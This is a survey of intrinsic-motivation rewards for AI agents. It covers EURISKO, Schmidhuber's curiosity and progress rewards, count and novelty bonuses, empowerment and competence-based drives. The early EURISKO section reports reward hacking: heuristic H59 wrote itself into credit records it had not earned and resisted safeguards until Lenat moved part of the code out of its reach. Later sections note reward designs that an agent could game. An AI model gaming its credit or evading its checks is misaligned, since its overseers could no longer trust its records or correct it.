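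### A heuristic that took the credit

EURISKO, which Lenat conceived in 1976, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could rate them, change them and create new ones. He applied it to several fields, including a wargame in which players design fleets of spaceships. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982.

In this domain, EURISKO recorded two kinds of worth separately. The energy gun's worth as a weapon in the game fell from 500 to 100, because it was ineffective against ships with enough armour and fleets that relied on it lost. Its worth as an object of study fell only from 500 to 400, after EURISKO had spent some time comparing it with other weapons and learned little. The second number measures interest, which can differ from usefulness because a useless weapon might still be worth studying.

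Lenat also saw a danger in getting bored too soon. Research in a field tends to slow down, then pick up when somebody makes an unexpected discovery. A person or machine that leaves whenever progress slows will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. He therefore gave EURISKO a separate agenda for each topic, so it could stay on one topic for anywhere from minutes to days of computing time.

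One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly rose almost to the maximum worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see why. When he monitored it closely, he found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so gained credit for conjectures it had not contributed to.

H59 needed no plan to cheat. EURISKO created many heuristics and favoured those with high recorded credit, so a rule that altered the record could outdo rules that made discoveries. It was also hard to stop, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. This is the kind of separation that Barto later described, with the critic outside the part that learns. (Another heuristic held that all heuristics created by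 the machine were terrible and should go. EURISKO chose it as one of the first to delete.)

EURISKO also won the wargame by exploiting loopholes, though in somebody else's measure of success rather than Lenat's own, which H59 had exploited. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship could fight as before. Lenat had no objection to such loopholes because he wanted to win the tournament.

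EURISKO's ratings also came partly from Lenat. During the work on the wargame, he went through the results about every 12 hours, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory and the program 40%.

### Measuring what the machine has learned

PURR-PUSS, AM and AM's successor EURISKO had measures connected with their own learning. The two simpler machines did not, since a tortoise had no memory to measure and Musicolour's thresholds tracked what the musician had been playing. PURR-PUSS recognised a novel event by comparing it with what it had already stored, so a bell that attracted it one day might not attract it the next. AM recorded how many examples it had found and how much effort they had taken, and its threshold rose as it completed tasks. But AM could complete many tasks while learning very little, just as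 PURR-PUSS could keep receiving new combinations of sounds from a radio without learning much. EURISKO came closer to measuring learning, because it lowered a concept's worth as an object of study when work on that concept led to little. None of the three calculated how quickly its predictions were improving, which later designers used as a reward.

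## Curiosity as a reward computed from prediction

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent at the Technical University of Munich that received reward for its prediction errors. A year later he proposed rewarding it for improving its predictions instead. Much of the later research on curious machines concerns better ways to calculate one of these two rewards.

### Rewarding errors

The 1990 agent consists of two networks. The *world model* predicts the next observation from earlier observations and actions, and the *controller* chooses the actions. After each action, the world model learns from the difference between what it predicted and what the agent observed. The controller receives a reward proportional to the same difference:

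r = k × prediction error

where k is a constant. If the agent also has a task, it adds this intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one and learns from the sum.

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, notes that exploring needs no separate system, because the controller learns which actions lead to bad predictions and repeats them. This gives the world model more practice where its predictions are poor. As the predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the controller turns to something else, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

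Many designers at the time trained world models on random actions. Schmidhuber (1991) objected in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that this wastes time on parts of the world the model already predicts well.

Richard Sutton offered another alternative to random exploration in 1990. His Dyna system learns partly by rehearsing with a model of its surroundings, and he gave it a bonus for actions it had not tried recently:

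bonus = κ√n

Here n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the action in that situation, and κ sets the size of the bonus. With κ at 0.02, the bonus is 0.2 after 100 steps and 1 after 2,500. An agent that has learned a good route through a maze will therefore eventually retry a blocked corridor, and may find that the barrier has moved. PURR-PUSS stopped seeking an event once it had recurred in the same context, whereas Sutton's bonus grows again after each try. This helps when the world changes, but it also sends the agent back to dead ends that have stayed the same. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, later derived bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and compared their method with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

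### The noisy-TV problem

A large prediction error does not always mean there is something to learn. If a television shows random static, the world model will still predict the picture badly after a thousand hours, and a reward for errors can keep the agent in front of the screen indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Suppose an agent can look at either of two screens. One shows a pattern that the agent's world model can learn, so the model's prediction error falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.1 and stays there. The other shows static, and the error is always 0.5.

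| Viewing | Error for the pattern | Fall since the last viewing | Error for the static | Fall since the last viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that receives the error as its reward looks at the pattern first, for a reward of 0.8. A second look would bring only 0.4, so it switches to the static for 0.5 and stays there, leaving the pattern half learned. Planning further ahead does not solve the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching static forever has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, while the first three viewings of the pattern together are worth about 1.24.

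Schmidhuber's 1991 reward is the fall in the error:

r = error before learning − error after learning

The second and third viewings of the pattern now bring rewards of 0.4 and 0.3, and the static brings none. Once the agent has learned the pattern, neither screen offers any reward, and the agent can look elsewhere. The pattern yields at most 0.7 in total, however often the agent returns to it, because there was only 0.7 of removable prediction error.

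*Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) adds that errors can persist because the world model is too limited to learn a real regularity, as well as because of random noise. An agent rewarded for progress abandons what it can't learn in both cases, which saves time. However, it will also abandon a subject whose error stays at 0.5 for a hundred viewings before it begins to fall. Lenat had also worried about leaving topics too early when he gave EURISKO a separate agenda for each one.

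An agent can learn to expect progress in places it has never visited. Schmidhuber's example is a room of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. No single box yields reward for long, but the controller can learn the simple rule of opening the next unopened red box.

### How the 1991 agent estimated its progress

To calculate the reward, Schmidhuber added a third component, the *confidence module*, which predicts how large the world model's error will be in each situation. The agent repeats the following steps.

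1. The controller chooses an action, or occasionally picks one at random.
2. The world model predicts the result, and the agent acts and observes what happens.
3. The world model learns from its error, and the confidence module adjusts its estimate of that error.
4. The agent subtracts the new estimate from the old one and adds any extrinsic reward.
5. Q-learning uses the sum to update the value of the action.

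When the agent is in front of the static, the confidence module's estimate settles near 0.5. The world model is still wrong, but the estimate has stopped changing, so the reward is close to zero.

A second version omits the confidence module. A network learns to predict how learning will change the world model's output, and the size of the predicted change becomes the reward. This filters out noise such as coin tosses. Heads might raise the world model's estimate by 0.05 and tails lower it by 0.05, so the average change is zero. With a learnable pattern, learning keeps moving the estimate in the same direction, so the average is not zero. If the agent took the size of each change before averaging, it would get a reward of 0.05 from every toss.

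Schmidhuber's colleague Reiner Wahnsiedler tested a curious agent in a simulated world with 100 states, some of which responded predictably and some at random. The world model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where it could still improve. Random search is a weak baseline in such a world, since it spends much of its time on states where there is nothing to learn. The published comparison omitted Sutton's bonus and the 1990 reward for errors, so it does not show how much of the gain came from measuring progress.

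### The cost of measuring progress

Prediction error is easy to measure because the agent needs only one prediction and one observation. To measure progress, the agent must compare the world model before and after learning, and the comparison is fair only if both versions predict the same data. Ideally, that data would be everything the agent has observed, but after a million observations, calculating one reward would take two million predictions. Schmidhuber's practical designs measured only the recent effects of learning. He also suggested testing the model during occasional "sleep" phases, though the rewards then arrive long after the actions that led to them.

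An estimate of progress based on only a few viewings can mislead the agent. The prediction error for static may average 0.5 but be 0.7 on one viewing and 0.3 on the next, which looks like progress of 0.4. Averaging over a hundred viewings removes most of this variation, but the agent may finish learning something easy before it has viewed it that many times.

The reward for progress also disappears once the agent has learned what there is to learn, so the controller's stored values soon become outdated. Schmidhuber acknowledged that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee the best behaviour under these conditions.

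In work from 1997 to 2002, he designed a reward that took into account the computation needed for learning. Two modules proposed small programs as experiments and bet on their results. If their predictions differed, the agent ran the experiment and the loser's stake went to the winner. Each module could therefore gain only by finding something that the other predicted wrongly, and it lost reward for the computation it used. Some tests of this system showed that curiosity could also speed up the collection of extrinsic reward.

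### Progress in a robot

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested learning progress on a Sony robot dog in 2007. They placed the dog on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite, a toy it could hit, and a second robot that responded to its sounds. The dog received no reward for using any of them.

Their program divided the robot's situations into regions and gave each region its own predictor. It calculated progress within a region as

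progress = average error some time ago − average recent error

and usually chose the action that promised the most. The regions prevent a trick that a simpler program could stumble on. If an agent with a single running error alternates between static, at 0.5, and a pattern it has already learned, at 0.1, its error falls by 0.4 every time it returns to the pattern. It could earn this "progress" forever without learning anything.

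The robot made undirected movements at first, then concentrated on particular kinds of action. Later it directed its actions at objects that responded to them, for example by biting the toy it could bite. The experimenters had not programmed this order, but they had chosen a small set of actions and toys that made it possible.

Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*, propose that the same motive shapes children's development. They describe a toddler who rolls and bangs a toy car, loses interest, and crosses the room to tear up a magazine. On their account, the child leaves the car when he no longer expects to improve at predicting what it does. They also suggest that the background level of dopamine in the brain signals learning progress. The robot shows that such a motive can produce an orderly sequence of play. It is weaker evidence that children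 have the motive, because others, including a preference for moderate novelty, could produce a similar sequence.

### Information gain

Another way to measure learning is to ask how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this in 1995. If the agent assigns probabilities to several possibilities, its reward is

r = sum over the possibilities of: new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

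This quantity is never negative, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit. For example, an agent may consider two hypotheses equally likely, that pressing a button lights a lamp 90% of the time and that it does so 10% of the time. If the agent presses the button and the lamp lights, the probability of the 90% hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the reward is 0.53 bits. If the lamp lights a second time, the probability rises to about 0.99, and the reward is only 0.10 bits. The lamp will still fail on one press in ten, so its behaviour never becomes fully predictable, but further presses soon bring almost no reward.

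The 1995 agent calculated the change in its probabilities for the next event. Many later designs calculate the change in beliefs about the rules of the environment, as in the lamp example. Both calculations depend on the possibilities the designer has allowed for. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π, which looks random to an agent that only collects statistics on digits, although a short program generates it. For a rich environment, listing the possible rules and updating their probabilities usually takes too much computation. In 2016, Rein Houthooft and colleagues approximated this calculation with a neural network that keeps a probability distribution over its weights, a method they called VIME.

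### Visit counts

The cheapest substitute for measuring learning is to count. Programs add a bonus such as

r = β / √N

where N is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. The agent needs no world model, and under suitable assumptions theorists can prove that it will find good behaviour within a limited number of steps.

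Plain counting fails when states hardly ever recur. In a video game, moving one enemy by one pixel produces a new screen, so nearly every count is 1. Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind therefore replaced the count in 2016 with an estimate from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. If the probability of a screen is p before the model learns from it and p′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

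N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If p is 0.02 and p′ is 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, so the agent treats the screen as if it had appeared about twice. A new screen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.

"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" reports a test of pseudo-count bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must cross dangerous rooms and collect keys for rare rewards. The agent with the bonus reached 15 rooms, compared with 2 for the agent without it.

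A changing screen of static can defeat curiosity rewards based on counting as well as those based on prediction, since each picture may be new. A radio exposed the same weakness in PURR-PUSS's search for new events. How much this affects an agent depends on whether its model treats all static as one kind of picture.

### Curiosity in deep networks

In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues returned to Schmidhuber's reward for errors with the *Intrinsic Curiosity Module*. Predicting every pixel of the next image would make the agent curious about leaves moving in the wind, so they had the module predict only a summary of the image. One network looks at two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this it has to develop a summary, φ, of the things that the agent's actions affect. A second network predicts the next summary, and its error is the reward:

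r = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ − actual φ‖²

The double bars denote the distance between the two summaries, and η sets the size of the reward. Leaves that blow about regardless of the agent's actions do not help the first network, so its training does not favor including them in φ.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent given only this curiosity reward crossed more than 30% of the first level. In a maze built on the game *Doom*, Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the image with random noise. An agent that predicted summaries of the image still found the goal, while one that predicted pixels did much worse.

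The summary does not filter out noise that the agent controls. Yuri Burda and colleagues later put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The picture depended on the agent's action, so the summary included it, and learning slowed sharply.

In 2018 Burda and another group of colleagues at OpenAI published *Random Network Distillation*, which doesn't predict the future at all. They give a network random weights and never train it. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output for each image the agent sees, and the reward is the remaining difference:

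r = ‖trained network's output − fixed network's output‖²

The second network predicts accurately for images similar to those it was trained on and poorly for unfamiliar ones. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so chance cannot affect the correct answer. The error is therefore closer to a measure of novelty than of surprise, and resembles a visit count that also includes similar images.

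This agent averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player. A later program, Go-Explore, which records promising positions and returns to them before exploring further, averaged more than 43,000 without game-specific knowledge. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, still using a random-network bonus but combining it with a second measure of novelty that reset each time a game restarted.

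### Bonuses that fade with knowledge

An intrinsic reward that never disappears can leave the agent doing something other than its task. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a bonus that fades as the agent learns, even in noisy surroundings. It estimates in advance how much information an action will bring. In its practical form, the agent trains several world models and compares their predictions:

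bonus = H(average of the predictions) − average H of the single predictions

H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The table shows the bonus for two world models that predict whether a light will be red or blue.

| Situation | First model's chance of red | Second model's chance of red | H of the average | Average H | Bonus |
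|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A light known to be random | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A light known to be red | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar light | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and third lights are equally unpredictable on average, but the models' predictions differ only for the third. More data would bring those predictions together but would never make the first light predictable.

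Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so the agent's values converge on those of its original task. The proof requires that the agent's initial assumptions allow for the true behaviour of the environment. The shrinking can be slow. Under their further assumptions, the bound on it falls as

n^(−1 / (2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions and α the smoothness of the environment's behaviour. If d/α is 2, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. If d/α is 8, it takes 1,024 times as much.

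Their first experiments used *Mountain Car*, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added noise, which in one version was greater at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. As the models learned, the disagreement bonus fell towards zero, while prediction error and ordinary uncertainty levelled off above zero.

They then let the agent plan by imagining 10 possible futures of 100 steps each. With the disagreement bonus, it solved the version with uneven noise in 18 of 20 runs, each in under 1,000 steps. With a bonus for ordinary uncertainty, it solved that version in 8 runs. Under even noise, it succeeded in 17 runs with the disagreement bonus and 10 with the other. Without planning, neither bonus led to a solution under even noise within 1,000 steps, so a good measure of ignorance was not enough by itself. Planning alone was not enough in a set of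 mazes, where an agent that planned without the bonus did little better than a standard learner.

The agent's advantage requires extra computation for several models and many imagined futures. Caron and colleagues recommend it when real experience is hard to collect, and accept that simpler bonuses may be enough when it is easy to collect. Disagreement can also fail without noise if all the models make the same confident mistake, because the bonus is then zero and the agent has no reason to check.

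### Measuring progress without retraining

Large sequence models offer a possible way around the cost of measuring progress. They can adapt to a new situation from the examples in their input, without any change to their weights, an ability known as *in-context learning*. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, use a trained model of this kind to judge the observations that a separate agent collects. Removing an observation from the input shows what the model would have predicted without it. Their new reward for an observation is

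r = sum over later observations of: log(probability with it) − log(probability without it)

If an observation raises the probability of one later result from 0.25 to 0.5, that result adds 1 bit to the reward.

They also prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals the true information gain, even on average, in every environment. This is because the reward counts better predictions as learning, but an observation can improve later predictions without teaching the agent any rules. For example, seeing a ball on the left of a table makes it easier to predict where the ball will be a moment later, even for somebody who already knows exactly how balls roll.

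The problem disappears when each result depends only on the chosen action and on fixed, hidden rules. In the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, for example, a guess does not change the code. In such cases, the new reward approaches the true information gain as the number of later observations grows.

Elmoznino and colleagues tried three tasks of this type: mapping an unknown surface, breaking *Mastermind* codes and discovering how potions change stones. In the ordinary version of *Mastermind*, a plain reward for surprise did almost as well as training on the task itself. They then had the game replace one particular colour with a random one before scoring each guess. The agent rewarded for surprise now did worse than one guessing at random, while the new reward still worked well. In the mapping task, some areas of the surface gave noisier measurements than others. As training went on, the agent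 rewarded for surprise collected more reward, but its data became less useful for mapping.

These tasks are small, and the agent starts over each time. The sequence model learned from randomly chosen actions, so its predictions may get worse when a curious agent collects very different data. The agent also gets no reward until the sequence ends. A robot that explores continuously would need an approximation, and its surroundings would rarely meet the condition under which the method is sound.

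### Are language-model agents curious?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that current agents built on large language models explore at random and should not be called curious. Developers can get more varied answers from such an agent by raising its temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Neither method improves the agent's predictions of how its surroundings will respond.

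They call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions. It must predict how the environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions during the current task, and choose actions partly for the improvement they are likely to bring. The improvement must also last after the original observations have left the agent's input. For open-ended curiosity, they also require the agent to decide for itself what to investigate.

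Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of two agents studying a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that best distinguishes between them. Both may find the answer, but only the second chooses its experiments in order to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues don't claim that discovery requires curiosity, since they credit existing systems with impressive discoveries within problems that people have defined.

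These conditions suggest tests that do not depend on how the agent works inside. To test the third condition, an experimenter could offer the agent two actions of similar value for the task, one more informative than the other. A curious agent should prefer the informative one, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter removes its intrinsic reward. To test the fourth, the experimenter could clear the agent's input and check whether its predictions are still accurate.

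One objection is that a language model's predictions do improve as it reads about the results of its actions. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the improvement does not by itself determine the agent's next action, and that it is lost when the text that produced it is gone. The first point is stronger than the second, because an agent that seeks out informative experiments all afternoon and forgets them overnight has a poor memory, but its behaviour that afternoon would match what most people mean by curiosity.

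Their examples show that the choice of reward is still open. WorldLLM, a system that writes its hypotheses in ordinary language and revises them as it explores, comes close to what they ask for. It did best with a reward for prediction error, the reward used in Schmidhuber's 1990 design. A reward for learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

### Twenty drives and a fruit fly

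Most tests of intrinsic rewards measure how well an agent explores or plays a game. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, asked instead which rewards produce behaviour and internal activity like an animal's. They trained agents in a simulated fruit-fly body with 20 intrinsic rewards, including the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation, and no extrinsic reward. Each agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning or grooming, every tenth of a second and made 50 million choices in training.

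They compared the trained agents with recordings of nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark. In one region of a fly's brain, activity 8 to 15 seconds before a turn weakly predicts the turn's direction. A statistical program that used this activity predicted left or right correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the fly's movements in the same period were correct 60.5% of the time.

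Nine of the 20 rewards failed immediately because they produced agents that never turned or turned only one way. Kutscher and colleagues judged DIAYN the best match. This method gives the agent a set of skills and rewards it when its observations show which skill it is using, so the skills become distinct.

| | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
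| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

DIAYN has the same ratio as the flies, but it is about 15 percentage points too predictable on both measures. Never Give Up, a curiosity method, is closer to the flies on each measure taken separately, so the case for DIAYN depends largely on other results. Individual flies differ in how strongly they favour left or right, and DIAYN's skills reproduced much of this range. After training, its internal activity was also related to turning and forward speed in nearly the same way as the flies' brain activity. This relationship was almost absent before training.

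The comparison covers one brain region, nine flies and a body that can only walk and groom. It also uses a single training programme, and some rewards might have done better with different settings. A close match would not show that flies compute DIAYN's reward, since evolution could have given them varied habits directly. A reward that matches the flies poorly can also be just as useful to an engineer, who may want a robot to explore more thoroughly than a fly does in the dark.

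## Competence and confidence as rewards

A curious agent earns reward for learning about its surroundings. Self-esteem concerns the agent itself, so its nearest counterpart in later research should be a reward that depends on how well the agent is doing. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for growing ability, for control over what happens next, and for certainty about their answers. Colby's simulated patient could restore its self-esteem by distorting a belief, and an agent could obtain some of these rewards in a similar way.

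### Knowing and being able

In 1890 the American psychologist William James defined self-esteem as a person's successes divided by their pretensions, meaning what they set out to be or do. A person can therefore raise it by achieving more or by attempting less.

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a class of rewards for robots that rests on much the same comparison. With a *competence-based* reward, the robot sets itself a goal, such as a position for its hand, and compares the goal with what it achieves. With a *knowledge-based* reward, such as prediction error or learning progress, the robot compares what it predicted with what it observed. *Morphological* rewards are based on comparing signals that arrive together, such as a flash and a sound, and need no earlier learning.

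A robot can have knowledge without competence. One that drops every cup it lifts may predict each fall perfectly. It then receives no more knowledge-based reward, although it still hasn't learned to hold a cup.

Oudeyer and Kaplan count all these rewards as intrinsic because they depend on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information means. Their definition includes a search for surprises of any kind but not a search for food.

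In 2004 Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez published an agent that built up skills in a simulated playroom. The room contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent had an eye and a hand, and could do simple things such as moving the hand to wherever the eye was looking. Its designers picked out changes in light and sound as important events. When one of these happened for the first time, the agent created a skill for bringing it about, along with a model that predicted whether the skill would work. The event then earned a reward each time it happened:

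r = τ × (1 − predicted probability of the event)

where τ sets the size of the reward. With τ at 1, switching on the light is worth 1 at first, 0.5 when the model gives it even odds, and 0.1 once the model gives it a 90% chance. By then the agent has better things to practise.

The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the music was on and the room was dark. Making it cry out could take 14 simple actions, but only a few skills. With an extrinsic reward for the cry, an agent that also received intrinsic rewards learned the task faster than one that received only the extrinsic reward.

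The agent became more competent with practice, but its reward measured surprise. A faulty switch that worked half the time would produce a reward of 0.5 indefinitely, and could hold the agent's attention much as static does.

### Choosing what to practise

Later designs measured success directly. In a 2013 paper, Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer had robots choose their own goals, favouring the kinds on which their competence was changing fastest. CURIOUS, a 2019 program by Cédric Colas and colleagues, used a similar method with a simulated robot arm. It regularly tested the arm on different kinds of goal. The more the arm's success rate on one kind had changed since earlier tests, the more often the arm practised it.

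In the constructed example below, an arm has attempted each goal ten times in an earlier period and ten times recently. It picks a goal completely at random 20% of the time. Otherwise, its chance of picking a goal is proportional to the change in its success rate on that goal.

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Size of change | Chance of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a point | 100% | 100% | 0 | 4% |
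| Push a cube | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 44% |
| Lift a cube | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 31% |
| Stack two cubes | 0% | 10% | 10 points | 17% |
| Move a cube that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 | 4% |

The arm mostly practises pushing, where it is improving quickly. Lifting comes next because the arm is getting worse at it and more practice may repair the skill. The gripper may have started to slip. The arm only occasionally checks how well it can touch a point or move the distant cube.

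A robot arm rewarded only for its success rate could keep touching the same point, which amounts to attempting less. Rewarding progress instead prevents this, because the arm cannot make progress on a goal it has already mastered.

Luck can still look like progress, as it can with prediction errors. If success depends on a coin toss, the success rates in two sets of ten attempts will differ by about 18 percentage points on average, and in two sets of a hundred by about 6.

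CURIOUS uses changes in competence only to choose goals. Once it has chosen a goal, the arm earns reward for reaching it. If the arm were rewarded for the size of the change instead, it could collect reward by alternating between failure and success.

### Control without achievement

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it senses later. They defined it as the largest possible mutual information between the two:

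E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the agent's action, or a series of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) measures how varied that state can be, and H(S′ | A) measures how uncertain it remains once the action is known. Empowerment is therefore high when the agent can reach many different states and can reliably choose between them. The maximum is taken over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

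If actions have no random effects, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a three-by-three grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay still, at each step.

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2.00 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
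| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |

An agent that seeks empowerment goes to the centre. It would not leave for a television showing static, because none of its actions affect the picture, but it might leave for a remote control with 100 working channels, because the choice of channel gives it 6.64 bits of empowerment. DIAYN, the skill-learning method from the fruit-fly comparison, rewards a related quantity.

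Empowerment has something in common with White's motive to have effects on the world, but it measures only what an agent *could* do, so an agent that reaches the centre of the grid can stay there, do nothing else, and keep receiving the highest reward available. The measure also ignores what the states are worth, so a choice of a hundred television channels counts for far more than a switch that can stop a fire.

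In practice an agent has to estimate its empowerment from a model of its surroundings, and the model may be wrong. If somebody locks a door that the model still shows as open, the agent will overestimate its control until it tries the door.

### Competence and certainty in PSI

In the 1990s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed PSI, an architecture that gives an artificial agent separate needs for competence and certainty. Of the designs discussed here, PSI comes closest to having both self-esteem and curiosity.

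PSI represents each need as a tank that slowly leaks, and the agent tries to keep every tank near its set level. Some needs are bodily, such as water and energy, and others are for competence and certainty. Meeting a need also adds to the competence tank, and failing to meet one drains it. Correct predictions fill the certainty tank, while surprises and unfamiliar objects drain it. Competence and certainty are therefore controlled variables, like the self-esteem of the simulated patient.

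The competence level also affects what the agent attempts. In a simplified version, the strength of a motive is the size of the need multiplied by the expected chance of success, which is the average of the agent's past success rate at that task and its general competence level. An agent that needs water slightly more than fuel can therefore still choose to look for fuel if it has been better at finding it.

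| Motive | Need | Past success | Strength at competence 0.8 | Strength at competence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find water | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Find fuel | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

At a competence of 0.8, the agent looks for water. After failures at unrelated tasks have lowered its competence to 0.2, it looks for fuel instead, which it needs less but is more likely to get. This looks more like low self-esteem than anything in the robot arm, where failures at stacking don't change the arm's expected success at pushing.

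In Dörner's account, the needs for certainty and competence interact. When something unexpected lowers certainty, an agent with high competence tends to investigate it, while one with low competence tends to retreat.

A PSI agent may be able to refill its competence tank with trivial successes, though not by changing a belief about itself. It can also gain certainty by staying where nothing happens, because predictions are easy there, but its bodily needs limit how long it can stay.

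### Four motives in a Lego robot

Few researchers have compared such motives on the same machine. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, did so with a crab-like Lego robot that had one motor for the legs on each side and a sensor for tilt and acceleration. It learned by Q-learning from one of four rewards, and no other reward told it what to do:

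- *Novelty* was high for postures the robot had not encountered recently.
- *Interest* was highest for moderately novel postures, and turned negative for very familiar ones.
- *Competence* favoured situations in which the robot's learning error was small but not zero.
- *Random* rewards served as a baseline.

Merrick ran each version five times, for about half an hour each time, and looked for cycles of movement that the robot repeated. All three motives produced about the same amount of repetition, which was more than random rewards produced. The robot tended to drop a cycle and come back to it later, up to three times, when the motive was novelty or interest. It usually kept to a cycle longer and then left it for good when the motive was competence.

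Most of the cycles consisted of simple actions such as raising and lowering the legs, and none of the rewards led the robot to walk. In an earlier experiment, a simpler robot with a single motor for all its legs had learned to walk using a variant of the competence reward. That variant also penalised staying in the same posture, so the designer had built in an incentive to move.

Novelty did at least as well as interest even though the sensors were noisy, contrary to the usual worry that noise will distract a robot rewarded for novelty. Merrick suggests that random readings seldom recur often enough for the robot to learn to seek them out. A television that always shows static would be a harder test, because the robot could learn to return to it.

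This experiment measures competence by how well the robot predicts its own future rewards, which has little to do with success at a goal. A crab that waves one leg in a predictable way can therefore have a low learning error and count as competent. When Merrick removed the interest reward's penalty for familiarity, the robot never moved. Its starting posture was only slightly interesting, but that was more than the zero it had stored for everything it had not yet tried.

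### Pride and surprise

*Self-mediated exploration in artificial intelligence inspired by cognitive psychology* (Assunção, Castelo-Branco and Menezes, 2023) describes agents built with two named emotions to reproduce a human study. In that study, people answered general-knowledge questions, received deliberately misleading feedback on some, and could then ask for more information.

Each agent contained a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Assunção and colleagues then gave it 30,000 images and replaced half of the labels with wrong ones, so that it would often be "mistaken" about digits it had read correctly. After each image, the agent calculated either pride or surprise. Pride depended on accuracy, a:

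pride = (100C)^(−(a − 1)²) + noise

where C varied between agents. With C at 2 and no noise, pride is 1 when every answer matches its label, 0.27 when half do and 0.005 when none do. Surprise was high when accuracy and confidence disagreed. A second network received only the emotion and chose how many more images of the same digit to examine, up to 64. It earned reward if accuracy on these images was higher than on the first one, and if pride rose or surprise fell.

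They trained 250 agents with each emotion. On average, exploration rose by 15.4% with increasing surprise, and the correlation between the two reached 0.311, close to the 0.285 and 0.262 found in people. Exploration fell by an average of 2.8% with increasing pride, but 222 of the 250 agents explored slightly more as pride rose. The average fell only because the other 28 explored less, most of them much less.

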